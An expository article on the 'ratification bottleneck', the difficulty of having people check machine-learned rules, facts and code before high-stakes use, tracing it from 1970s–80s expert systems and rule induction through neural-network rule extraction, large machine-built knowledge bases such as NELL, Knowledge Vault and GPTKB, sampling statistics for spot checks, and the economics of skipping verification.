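# The knowledge ratification bottleneck: checking what machines have learned before high-stakes use

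## What is the ratification problem, and where did it come from?

The ratification problem is the difficulty of deciding whether to accept what a machine has learned before anyone relies on it. Computers can now produce rules, predictions, program code and factual claims much faster than people can establish that any of it is correct. This hardly matters for film recommendations, but it does for high-stakes systems such as air traffic control or nuclear reactor control. A system is high-stakes if its malfunction can kill people, harm their health, deprive them of liberty or lose very large sums of money. Many researchers have concluded that people should check learned knowledge before such a system uses it, and that the knowledge or its accompanying explanations must therefore be in a form people can check. Others hold that a proven record is enough, or that machines and institutions can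 take over the checking.

The problem grew out of expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that tried to reproduce a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. Several of today's arguments about AI were in print by 1985, often with chess as the example.

### One rule from a lung clinic

PUFF was a program for diagnosing lung disease that Stanford researchers built with a San Francisco medical centre. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, printed one of its rules in full. Slightly simplified, it runs:

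> IF the patient's airways are at least mildly obstructed, the lungs are at least slightly impaired at passing gas into the blood, total lung capacity is at least 110 percent of predicted, and the share of air left after breathing out is at least 10 points above predicted, THEN the evidence for emphysema is strong (0.9, where 1.0 means definite).

A specialist supplied the 55 rules in PUFF's knowledge base, the store of facts and rules that a system draws on to reach conclusions. If the program had worked out a rule from patients' records instead, that rule would count as learned knowledge, which is whatever a system acquires from data or generates itself and then relies on. Learned knowledge can also be numerical weights, stored facts or stated claims.

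Suppose the written specification has a threshold of 110 percent and a programmer types 101. Verification, which means checking that something meets its written specification, should catch the slip. But 110 may itself be the wrong threshold, perhaps for very old patients, and then the program can match its specification and still mislead the doctor. Catching that error takes validation, which means checking that something is right for the world it will be used in. Usage varies, and the handbook chapter *Validating Underlying Knowledge* splits validation into a semantic kind and a logical kind, which looks for inconsistency among the rules and so can miss rules that are consistent but wrong about lungs.

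Ratification is the decision by responsible people, after checking, to accept a piece of learned knowledge for use. A physician who reads the emphysema rule, tries it against cases and agrees to let the clinic use it has ratified it, and will have to answer for it. When knowledge arrives faster than people can ratify it, the resulting ratification bottleneck limits how much of it anyone can safely use. The phrase "knowledge ratification" is rare and its origin is unclear. Writers on the subject mostly use other terms. Imperial College London's *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, for instance, describes a "verification bottleneck" in research, where AI generates hypotheses faster than laboratories, clinical trials and peer review can deal with them. Most of that checking is validation in the sense just given.

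### Rules that came from people

According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), the first expert system was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings. Many others followed, and from early on their builders expected them to explain their decisions. *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie, 1985) defined an expert system as a program that gives intelligent advice and can also explain and justify its decisions on demand. Donald Michie, who ran a machine-intelligence laboratory in Edinburgh, allowed that a program that made good decisions without explaining them might be very valuable, but he placed it in a different category of software.

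These programs could explain their results fairly easily because of how they worked. Each had a knowledge base and an inference engine, which ran in a cycle. The engine found the rules whose IF part matched the current case, selected one, and carried out its THEN part, which might add a conclusion to the record of the case or ask the user a question. To explain a result, the program only had to display the rules it had used. In MYCIN, a Stanford system for infectious diseases, a doctor could type "why" in response to a question to see the rule the program was trying to apply, or ask "how" to see the chain of rules behind a conclusion.

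Both answers explained less than their names suggest. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, points out that a "why" answer justified the system's question without any deep causal reasoning. Rule traces could also be repetitive, refer to internal calculations that meant nothing to the user, or give the wrong level of detail. And displaying the rules of a badly organised knowledge base doesn't make it transparent if each rule has hundreds of conditions.

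Putting the rules into the program took the most work. A knowledge engineer sat with a specialist, worked through cases and wrote down rules until the program's answers looked right. (Feigenbaum shortened the job title from Michie's phrase "epistemological engineering".) For PUFF, the team chose 100 cases that spanned the range of lung disease. The specialist was sometimes surprised, and sometimes frustrated, when the rules led logically to wrong diagnoses, and the specialist and the engineers kept correcting them. They then tested PUFF on 150 new cases. Its diagnoses agreed with the expert ones roughly 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match had to be to count. This agreement doesn't show that the diagnoses were correct, since PUFF and the experts could both be wrong about a patient.

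PUFF took under 50 hours of the specialist's time, a little less than an hour per rule. Other projects took months, largely because experts cannot state much of what they know. In Feigenbaum's words, the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". This difficulty is the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, which Michie called the Feigenbaum bottleneck. Michie thought that after nearly ten years of work on expert systems, ten at most were earning money. Tests in Edinburgh had also shown that the more complex a skill is, the less of it an expert can put into words, and that this limit appears at a surprisingly low level of complexity.

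The method was slow, but the specialist who stated a rule was also vouching for it. Acquisition and ratification were therefore nearly the same step, though this became obvious only once it was no longer true.

### Rules that came from examples

Experts who cannot state their rules can still train apprentices, mostly by showing them well-chosen cases. Rule induction copies this approach. A program receives examples with the right answers and infers rules that fit them. DENDRAL's successor, Meta-DENDRAL, already did this for mass spectra. The method that caught on commercially was ID3, which the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan developed from a psychologist's algorithm of the 1960s.

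In ID3, every example is a fixed list of attributes plus a category. The program takes a small working set of examples and builds a decision tree, a branching series of tests that sorts them all correctly. It tries the tree on further examples and keeps only the ones the tree gets wrong. Once it has enough of these, it adds them to the working set, discards the tree and builds a new one. It stops when a tree has correctly sorted as many new examples as the user requires. Nothing guarantees that the final tree is right unless it is tested on every possible case.

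Michie's main example is an earlier experiment in Illinois, in which Chilausky, Jacobsen and Michalski set out to diagnose nineteen soybean diseases from 35 descriptors of the plant. Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist who specialised in those diseases, wrote rules in the usual way, through dialogue with the computer scientists. His rules correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 376 new cases, and with more work he raised that to 93 percent. A program that induced its rules from 307 diagnosed cases misclassified one of the 376. Jacobsen gave up his own rules and adopted the machine's as his reference material.

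He could do that because he could read them. Michie's laboratory made the same step routine. The program displayed the induced rules on a screen, and the specialist had to say whether she understood them and could check them in her head. If not, she edited them or supplied more examples, and the cycle began again. The expert now judged rules that induction had produced instead of stating them herself, which was ratification, though it wasn't called that.

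Quinlan then used ID3 to build a decision tree that no expert could judge. Its task was to decide whether, in a chess ending with king and rook against king and knight, the side with the knight would lose within three moves, counting each player's moves separately. ID3 built the tree, which had 177 nodes, in 34 seconds from 715 examples and 49 attributes that had taken considerable human work to choose. The tree ran five times faster than the best program Quinlan could write by hand, which had taken him months. It was "completely opaque" to a chess master, who, Michie stresses, could not make sense of even small parts of it. Michie adds that industrial partners had met the same problem in circuit-board fault finding and process control. The tree was a black box, meaning that people could see its outputs but could not understand how it reached them. Michie thought this was tolerable in some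 uses, but not in the software of nuclear power stations or the American nuclear warning system. He proposed breaking a large problem into a hierarchy of small ones, with a readable rule for each, and later graded kinds of machine learning by whether people could understand and use the results.

In *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, Bloomfield doubted that readability was enough. Induction from incomplete examples is conjecture, and an expert who finds a rule plausible has not shown it to be valid. If every patient in a training set happens to have a different age, then age separates the cases perfectly but predicts nothing. A doctor would notice that problem but could miss a more plausible attribute that was equally spurious, since experts cannot explain everything they know. Bloomfield suspected that the old bottleneck would be "merely superseded" by the problems spurious rules cause.

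Bratko and Michie replied in *Some comments on rule induction*. They cited the soybean figures, said that good induction programs discard irrelevant attributes if the training set is not too small, and reported that in many applications induction had given faster and more accurate results than interviews. (They disclosed that Michie was a director of the company that sold the program Bloomfield had criticised.) They seem to have the stronger case on accuracy, at least for problems with plenty of examples. But in *More comments on rule induction*, Bloomfield raised an objection that accuracy figures do not answer. When an induced rule base runs into a contradiction, somebody can always add an attribute that removes it. To know whether the new attribute is relevant, an expert has to find reasons, which is the slow work that induction was supposed to avoid.

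### Thompson's table and the human window

*The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) describes a table much larger than a decision tree with 177 nodes. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented a program for the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. With best play the queen wins from all but a few starting positions. Thompson had no complete set of rules for the ending, so he made the computer work backwards through every possible position, about four million of them, and store the best move for each in the table. During play the program only looked up its move.

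Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the queen against the program's rook. Every position they faced was winning, but they failed to win despite many attempts. Chess players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending, yet the program did so repeatedly, whenever that would put off defeat the longest. Berliner and Day wanted to know its strategy, but the only explanation they could get from Thompson or the program was "It's in the table."

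Thompson's table had exhaustive calculation behind it. It was right and the masters' cardinal rule was unreliable, so one could well take the story as a reason to trust black boxes. Michie and Johnston base their warning on a different setting, in which two supervisors of an automated transport or defence system see it do something as strange as splitting king from rook. They have to decide whether this is a brilliant move or a malfunction, and when they query the system, it repeats the same answer. The supervisors' ignorance is dangerous because a table of what to do with aircraft would not have the guarantee that exhaustive calculation gave Thompson's.

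Many chess programs search ahead through possible moves and replies instead of looking them up. Such a program can account for its choice in full by printing its whole analysis, but the printout might contain a hundred million positions. That is too much for people to follow, whereas look-up gives them too little to go on. Michie and Johnston call the narrow band between these two designs the "human window". Within it, a program's reasoning and memory are both on a human scale, which they put at about seven items in short-term memory and around twenty yes-or-no discriminations a second. Whether a program falls in the window doesn't depend on how well it performs, since strong and weak programs can sit anywhere along the range. A friendlier screen doesn't move a program into the window either, because the knowledge inside has to take the form of concepts the user already has.

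They expected this to mean that "performance must be sacrificed for the sake of transparency". They thought the sacrifice worthwhile because machines, unlike people, keep getting cheaper. The sacrifice may not always be necessary. The soybean rules were more accurate than the expert's, and he could read them.

Their main example of the danger of too much information is Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a small valve stuck on 28 March 1979 and shut off cooling water. Between 100 and 200 alarms went off within the first few minutes. President Carter's commission concluded that "inappropriate operator action", caused by confusion, turned an incident into a serious accident. No machine learning was involved, so the accident is evidence about control rooms and only by analogy about machine-learned knowledge. It does support the claim that people can have every reading in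 front of them and still be unable to check anything. A closer example is a Dutch steel mill in 1975, where the operators did not fully understand the programs in the controlling computer. They therefore stood back until things were clearly going wrong, and output fell below that of older plants.

Michie and Johnston therefore require that a system's decisions be "not only scrutable but refutable". A person must be able to see the grounds for a decision, show that they are mistaken, and stop the decision. Their example is an officer whose screen shows twenty incoming Russian missiles, and who needs to ask what the report is based on before doing anything irreversible. The example was plausible, since American forces had received three false alerts of a Soviet attack within eight months in 1979 and 1980, one of them because an operator had loaded an exercise tape by mistake.

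Michie and Johnston consider openness essential only where a problem is so hard that people and machines must work on it together, or where lives or the economy depend on the answer. They accept a black box for a task such as scheduling jobs, if it does better than a human manager. They mention a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that could not explain anything. Doctors kept using it only under pressure from above, despite its potential to save lives. Michie and Johnston count this against the program, but if it was as good as they imply, the doctors' distrust also did harm.

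### The case for opening neural networks

In the 1990s the same worry attached itself to artificial neural networks, programs whose knowledge consists of numerical weights that training adjusts little by little. There is no rule in a network to display. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that without some ability to explain themselves such networks might never realise their full potential, and surveyed ways of extracting rules, that is, of deriving readable rules that reproduce what a trained network does. Joachim Diederich restated their motives in 2008 for support vector machines, another method whose results are hard to read. They were these:

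- Users need explanations. A novice can learn from them, and anyone can use them to check a system's internal logic.
- Transparency, meaning that people can get at a system's internal states and interpret them unambiguously, lets them look for regions where it is likely to decide badly.
- Engineers who must verify a large piece of software have to verify the network inside it too. Extracted rules give them something to compare with the specification. Diederich calls this about half-way to verification, because the comparison proves nothing about how the network will behave.
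- An experienced person who reads the rules can predict where the network will fail on new cases, and can see which kinds of case the training data hardly covered.
- A network may have picked up a relationship that no scientist knows about. It stays buried in the weights until someone gets it out.

Diederich goes further on transparency, calling it "mandatory" for neural networks or support vector machines to be accepted in air traffic control, power plant operation or surgery. He cites no regulation or accident record to support so strong a word. His claim is also about acceptance, and people can accept an unsafe system or reject a safe one. He concedes that extraction tends to produce many rules, each with many conditions, and that such large sets explain little or nothing. The only motive from 1995 that he thought might no longer apply was acquiring knowledge for expert systems, the bottleneck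 that had started the work.

### What needs ratifying now

Readable rules are still in use and remain the easiest learned knowledge to ratify. A specialist can review them one at a time, as Jacobsen did, and the difficulty is their number and length.

King's example of accurate prediction without the explicit theories that scientists have traditionally wanted is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its accompanying database contains predictions for more than 200 million proteins. A biologist can test any of those predictions in a laboratory, but the network's trained weights contain no statement about proteins that she could accept or reject.

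Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, also produce claims and computer code that need checking. A competent person could check any line of this output because it is in plain English or a familiar programming language, even though the weights that produced it are as unreadable as AlphaFold's. How much people actually check varies widely. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) proposes a scheme for engineering projects in which a language model helps with drafting and searching, while a named human makes every assertion that enters the shared store of knowledge. The paper defends this by analogy with existing safety-critical work, where engineers may use tools whose internal workings nobody has certified, as long as qualified people verify the output. The proposal would return a person to the role that PUFF's specialist had.

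*Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI* (2026) describes a knowledge base, built by AI agents, about materials that convert heat into electricity. The researchers say they did not verify every AI output line by line, and they warn that agreement between the two families of models they used does not guarantee correctness. In a random audit of 30 statements from the knowledge base, Anthropic's model Claude judged whether each was consistent. The researchers read the statements and Claude's judgements but did not compare them with the source records.

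## Why can people not check everything a machine learns?

An audit of 30 statements is small, but nobody checks more than a tiny fraction of a large machine-built knowledge base. The most obvious reason is that machines have been producing facts by the million since about 2010, and each fact now costs a small fraction of a cent to produce.

### NELL, Knowledge Vault and GPTKB

Carnegie Mellon University's NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, started extracting facts from web pages in January 2010 and ran continuously for years. Its builders gave it several hundred categories and relations (sports, athletes, which athlete plays which sport), about a dozen examples of each, and 500 million web pages. Several methods searched for new examples, each using different evidence, such as the spelling of a phrase, the words around it or the layout of the page. In each cycle, a central component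 evaluated the candidates, added the best-supported ones to the knowledge base and retrained every method on the result.

By July 2017, NELL held about 117 million "beliefs", as the team called them, but only 3.8 million were high-confidence. Team members and visitors to the website flagged about 1,500 mistakes a month, while the knowledge base grew by an average of 1.3 million entries a month. Unflagged mistakes could spread because NELL trained on its own output. It began classifying phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as positions in a sports team.

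*Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) describes a larger system, built at Google. Programs called extractors pulled candidate facts from web pages as triples (subject, relation, object), such as "Tom Cruise, date of birth, 3 July 1962". A second component estimated how plausible each triple was from what was already in Freebase, a large database that people had helped to compile and verify. For example, if an extractor reported that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, the fact that he had been US president would make the report less plausible. A third component combined the evidence into a probability. The system rated 271 million of 1.6 billion triples at least 90 percent likely to be true.

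The Google team measured accuracy mostly by comparison with Freebase. A triple giving a person's birthplace, for example, counted as true if Freebase contained it and false if Freebase gave only a different birthplace. If Freebase gave none, the team left the triple out, as it did with 60 percent of all triples. In a companion paper on combining the extractors' output, *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) put the accuracy of the raw triples at about 30 percent. Among triples that their best method rated as more than 90 percent likely to be true, accuracy was 94 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because when the team checked by hand 20 supposed errors to which the method had given a probability of 1, ten were correct, and Freebase was incomplete or gave the answer at a different level of detail. But in a 2014 talk with the same title, Dong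 said Google required 99 percent accuracy of the Knowledge Graph it used in search. *Generations of Knowledge Graphs* (2023) concedes that web extraction yielded less knowledge than its builders had expected.

GPTKB is a knowledge base that takes its facts from a language model instead of the web. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) began by asking OpenAI's model GPT-4o-mini for triples about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. They had the model pick out the people, places and organisations in its answers, asked it about each of those, and repeated the process ten layers deep. This produced 101 million triples in 27 hours and cost $3,500. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with the stronger GPT-4.1, which took 18 days and cost $14,136. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents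 the latest version, which is smaller and more accurate, and calls evaluating all of it "infeasible".

| Knowledge base | Entries | Measured accuracy | Entries people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL | 117 million (2017) | 74% in an early estimate (2010) | About 11,000 in one evaluation, plus flagged mistakes |
| Knowledge Vault (2014) | 1.6 billion | About 30% overall, 94% of those rated above 0.9 | 65 in the published error analyses |
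| GPTKB (2024) | 101 million | 31% true, 61% plausible, 8% implausible or false | None reported; another language model judged 1,000 |
| GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | 100 million | 75% true | 100 |
| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | 38.4 million | 94.5% true, 2% false | 200 |

The accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because each team used its own test of truth. But the rise between the last two versions of GPTKB is too large for differences in scoring to explain. Throughout, people have looked at only a tiny number of entries.

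### A hundred million minutes

If a person can check one fact a minute, checking 100 million facts would take about 1.67 million hours, or about 830 years at 2,000 working hours a year. GPT-4o-mini produced that many facts in a little over a day.

One minute is enough to check Tom Cruise's birthday, but the founding date of an obscure company would take much longer. At one minute per triple, 830 people could check GPTKB v1.5 in a year. Large shared efforts are possible, as volunteers have shown by building Wikidata, a public knowledge base with 1.62 billion statements, over more than ten years. But human work is expensive and slow compared with the machine's output. Hu and colleagues cite an estimate of $2 to $6 per triple for knowledge bases built by hand. At that price, 100 million triples would cost $200 million to $600 million, compared with $3,500 by machine. And in the year that 830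 people spent checking GPTKB v1.5, its makers could have produced another twenty knowledge bases of the same size.

High-stakes uses need specialists, usually more than one. The handbook chapter *Validating Underlying Knowledge* recommends asking at least four experts about each important assumption in an expert system, which would raise the 830 working years to more than 3,300. If N experts all approve an item, the chapter puts the confidence in it at 1 − 1/2^N, or 94 percent for four experts and 98 percent for six. This formula accounts only for agreement by luck, as when four tossed coins all land heads, and not for a mistake that the whole profession shares. Chess masters, for example, would have unanimously approved the rule about never separating king and rook.

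Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that better machines reduce the need for human checking only by a constant factor. If a person must inspect a fixed share of a machine's output, doubling the output doubles the inspection, however small the share. Liang admits that this is "essentially bookkeeping", because it follows from the assumption that every piece of output needs some human attention. That assumption fails where a machine can check the result, as with mathematical proofs and code that has good tests, and there the human effort can stop growing. No such mechanical check exists for facts about lungs or companies.

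### Why the whole is harder to check than its parts

The sum above treats a knowledge base as a set of separate facts, which is about right for a table of birthdays but wrong for rules. Suppose one rule in a medical program recommends penicillin for a certain chest infection, and another forbids penicillin for patients who are allergic. A doctor who reads either rule alone will approve it. The rules conflict only when a patient has both the infection and the allergy, and the program then needs another instruction about which one to follow.

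A checker has to compare rules with each other to find every conflict of this kind. A base of 1,000 rules contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Some conflicts appear only when three rules are combined, and there are about 166 million sets of three. Most pairs of rules are unrelated, and a program can set aside those that share no condition or conclusion. But the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. Summarising a 1990 paper by engineers at Carnegie Group and Ford, Buchanan wrote in *Articles Alert* that correctness becomes more and more difficult to ensure as a knowledge base grows.

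*Validating Underlying Knowledge* describes two properties of a knowledge base as a whole. A base is consistent if all its conclusions can be true together, and complete if it reaches a conclusion for every possible input. Completeness is hard to achieve because a program that asks only 30 yes-or-no questions can face more than a billion combinations of answers. Software can do much of this checking, but it cannot detect something that everybody forgot. The chapter gives the example of an investment adviser whose rules are consistent and complete but consider only a client's spare income and tolerance for risk. Because the rules ignore debts and age, the advice may be bad even though no rule contains a logical error.

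GPTKB has many similar faults. Its first version contained 318,000 statements that one person was another's spouse, but only 8,000 had a matching statement in the other direction. Each statement could be true, so a checker reading them one at a time would have no reason to reject any. The same version also had five entries for the river Elbe under slightly different names, and gave its length as both 1,094 km and 1,091 km. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) attribute such duplicates to language models' lack of a built-in representation of the things they describe.

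GPTKB 2.0 therefore gives each thing an identifier and a short description, and a language model decides whether each newly mentioned name belongs to a known thing. These decisions need checking too, because a wrong merge attaches one thing's facts to another. In a sample of 100 cases where the model had merged two different names, 9 were wrong. The descriptions also help with checking. An automatic judge could confirm 92.8 percent of triples when it saw the description of their subject, but only 80 percent without it. Some entries can't be understood on their own, so the one-minute check has to include finding out what the entry is about.

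Agreement between sources can also mislead. Dong and colleagues found that triples with about 1,000 pieces of support, each a combination of an extractor and a web page, were right only 75 percent of the time. One faulty extractor could make the same mistake on many pages, and each repetition counted as more support.

Small error rates also compound when a system draws on many entries in a row. If each step in a chain of reasoning is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, Liang calculates that all 100 steps in a chain will be right only 36.6 percent of the time (0.99^100). To keep each stretch at least 80 percent reliable, a person would have to intervene about every 22 steps.

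*Validating Underlying Knowledge* concludes that it is "impossible in practice to validate all the items in a knowledge base". It recommends using a hazard analysis to find the assumptions on which safety depends, then testing first the ones that experts dispute. It says unvalidated knowledge should be used only where an error would have no serious consequence. This advice is sensible for a few thousand rules, but with tens of millions of entries even deciding what to test first would be a large job, so people check samples instead.

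### What a sample proves

Checking a sample is a good way to estimate an error rate. People judged 4 of 200 triples from GPTKB 2.0 to be false, so the true rate is probably between 0.8 and 5 percent, or between 300,000 and 1.9 million false triples in the whole base. The precision of the estimated rate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the base. But the sample doesn't show which of the unchecked triples are false, and an engineer or a doctor relies on particular triples.

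Samples are much less useful when even one or two errors would make the whole thing unacceptable. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out how much less. Take an AI-written report with n claims, of which f are false or unsupported. A checker picks b claims at random and passes the report if all of them hold up. The probability that the bad report passes is

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

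where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from n. The top line counts the samples that happen to miss every false claim, and the bottom line counts all possible samples. With 40 claims, 2 of them false, and 5 checked, there are 658,008 possible samples, and 501,942 of them miss both errors. So q is about 0.76, and the bad report passes roughly three times in four.

The checker wants to know something slightly different, namely how likely it is that a report which has passed is sound. That depends also on p, the probability that the report was sound before anyone looked. By Bayes' rule the answer is

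p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If half of all reports are sound, p is 0.5. Out of 1,000 reports, all 500 sound ones pass, and so do about 381 of the 500 bad ones. About 57 percent of the 881 that pass are therefore sound. Checking five claims has raised the checker's confidence that a passing report is sound from 50 percent to 57.

The formula gives the following results for reports of different lengths, each with two false claims if it is bad:

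| Claims in the report | Chance a bad report passes (5 checked) | Chance a passed report is sound (5 checked) | Checks needed for 80% confidence | Checks needed for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

If people check a fixed number of claims, adding true claims to a bad report makes it more likely to pass, so passing is weaker evidence that a report is good. To stay equally confident, people have to increase the number of checks about as fast as the report grows.

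Bańka and Chudziak also tested the model on FEVEROUS, a public collection of claims labeled by whether the evidence supports them. For each setting, they assembled 1,000 sound and 1,000 bad reports and simulated 20 reviews of each. With two false claims per bad report and five checks per review, the share of bad reports that passed rose from 22.0 percent at 10 claims to 88.0 percent at 80, and the chance that a passed report was sound fell from 82.0 to 53.2 percent. The share of all reports that passed rose from 61 to 94 percent, so a manager who watched only the pass rate would have thought quality was improving. More checking helped, but slowly. With 80 claims per report and five errors in each bad one, going from 3 checks to 10 raised the chance that a passed report was sound from 55.0 to 66.7 percent. A second collection, FEVER, gave nearly the same results.

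This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The simulation drew claims at random and used the labels as a perfect checker, as the formula assumes, so the two were almost certain to agree. The result confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how people check real AI output, as the paper acknowledges. If a real checker misses one false claim in five, the 57 percent in the worked example drops to about 55. But a good checker picks the claims that look odd or matter most instead of choosing at random, and may do considerably better than the formula predicts.

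The starting probability matters more than either of these. If 90 percent of a system's reports are sound, a report that passes five checks out of 40 is sound with probability 0.92, so the checks raise the probability by only 0.02. Somebody still needs grounds for the 90 percent, and a few spot checks on each report don't provide them.

The amount of checking needed depends on the stakes. In the model, it makes sense to accept a report that passes the check if the chance that it is sound is at least L / (V + L), where V is the value of accepting a sound report and L is the loss from accepting a bad one. If the loss is nine times the value, the threshold is 90 percent, and a checker has to look at 53 claims out of 80. If the loss is 99 times the value, the threshold is 99 percent and the checker has to look at 72, so sampling for high-stakes uses means checking nearly every claim.

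This problem is smaller when errors are common. If false claims make up a fifth of every bad report, whatever its length, the chance that a passed report is sound falls only from 0.819 at 10 claims to 0.761 at 80, because a longer bad report contains more errors to find. Samples therefore work worst on output that is almost entirely right, which is the kind that better models produce.

### The incentive to skip the check

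Even where checking is feasible, someone has to pay for it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theoretical paper on the transition to artificial general intelligence, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe the problem as a race between two costs. The cost to automate a task falls quickly because computing gets cheaper and recorded knowledge accumulates. The cost to verify the result falls slowly because verification takes human time and experience, and the consequences of some decisions take years to appear. This widens the gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to verify, which they call the "measurability gap".

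This would explain which uses of AI became popular first. A person can judge a chat reply, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds, so checking takes almost no effort compared with the value of the output. As machines take on longer and riskier tasks, more work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Runaway Risk Zone", and they expect firms to enter it knowingly, because a firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk.

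Suppose, as a made-up example, that a machine-written safety assessment has a 1 percent chance of containing an error that would cost $10,000, and an expert could find any such error for $60. The expected damage is $100, so the check is worth paying for. But if the firm would bear only a tenth of the damage, the check saves it an expected $10 and costs it $60, so it will skip the check. A competitor that does check will have higher costs. The paper proposes making firms liable for more of the damage, which would increase how much they save by checking.

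*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for how much output gets checked when people's time is limited. If machines can check a share m of all output and people have time for some fraction of the rest, the share that gets checked is m + (1 − m) × (human capacity / human workload), up to a maximum of 1. For example, if machines can check 20 percent and people can check half of the remainder, the share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If output then doubles and the number of checkers stays the same, the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. If machines can check everything, the share stays at 1 however much output grows.

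Both models depend on human checking capacity growing slowly, which isn't guaranteed. Gan found that at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where researchers review each other's papers, the number of reviews has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. But since 2022 reviews have become shorter, and reviewers have reported less confidence in them. The conference may have kept up by checking each paper less carefully, though length and stated confidence are crude measures of care.

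Catalini and colleagues also predict that the supply of checkers will shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, and if machines take over the tasks that juniors used to do, fewer juniors will become experts. The mechanism is plausible, since the specialists who corrected PUFF's rules had learned from years of cases, but it lacks evidence so far. Gan tested whether young workers' employment had fallen more in occupations that consist mostly of producing work than in those that consist mostly of judging it, and found no effect, though the test could not measure hiring. A shortage of experts would in any case take years to show up, because today's experts trained before the machines arrived.

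### What a steady revert rate would show

If checking capacity is as limited as these arguments suggest, a sudden jump in output should let more errors through. Software is a good place to look for this because firms record every change to a program. Suppose a firm orders its developers to double their output with AI, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The developers do so, and the share of changes that the firm later reverts, or undoes, stays the same.

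That result would count against the simplest version of the bottleneck argument. If overwhelmed reviewers had begun approving code that plainly didn't work, engineers would have had to undo much of it, and the share of reverted changes should have gone up.

The revert rate would be a weaker measure of errors that nobody noticed. Gan notes that recorded failures generally depend on the chance that a problem exists, the chance and speed of finding it, and the chance that someone then takes formal action. Suppose 4 percent of changes used to be faulty and engineers found and reverted half of them, for a revert rate of 2 percent. If the faulty share doubled to 8 percent but engineers found and reverted only a quarter, the rate would still be 2 percent. Overworked reviewers could cause this, but people could not detect it from the revert rate alone.

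Engineers also often fix a bad change with another change instead of reverting it, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. Even if the firm reverts the same percentage of changes, twice as many changes means twice as many reverts, and some of the reverted changes will have already done damage.

Software is also an unusually forgiving field for such a test. Automated tests catch many errors before a person looks, so the machine-checkable share in Gan's formula is high, and a company can usually undo a bad change within minutes, whereas no one can undo a wrong dose of medicine. A steady revert rate would be good evidence that a firm can double its output of code without a visible rise in failures, but much weaker evidence about air traffic control or drug safety. A more informative test would have experienced engineers re-examine a random sample of changes accepted before and after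 the order, without knowing which were which, and count the faults the first reviewers missed.

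## Can testing replace checking the knowledge itself?

All the checkers described so far read rules, facts or code. Alternatively, responsible people can ratify a system based on its measured performance, without reading what it has learned. Doctors judge drugs this way when nobody understands how they work. This approach works well for some high-stakes systems, and may even work better than reading the knowledge. But where a failure must be extremely rare, no practical amount of testing can show that it is.

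### The case for accuracy first

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than fifty years, and how it works is still uncertain. Patients would have gone without both drugs if doctors had insisted on an explanation first.

Good explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. The researchers stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying at higher rates than those who weren't. About half the drugs that reach the final phase of testing fail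 there, although scientists had reasons to expect each of them to work.

This is a serious challenge to ratification by reading. A physician who approves PUFF's emphysema rule because it makes medical sense is using the same kind of judgement that once approved radical mastectomy. A count of right and wrong diagnoses doesn't depend on anyone's theory of the disease. Doctors' own decisions are often opaque too. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in the trials, the doctor adjusts the treatment from experience and may be unable to say exactly how. A program's accuracy is easier to measure than a doctor's, because researchers can run the program on thousands of cases with known answers.

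If the opaque system is also the more accurate one, more patients die when doctors avoid it. Suppose an opaque system finds 85 percent of cases of a certain cancer and an interpretable one finds 80 percent. Among 10,000 people with the cancer, the interpretable system misses 500 more. Some defenders of accuracy have therefore called the preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that patients benefit only if doctors interpret a system's output well, so a slightly less accurate system that doctors understand could save more people. That may be true, but it is a claim about outcomes, which a trial that follows patients can test. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) note another reply in *What is Interpretability?*, that simpler models sometimes match the accuracy of complex ones, in which case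 doctors don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

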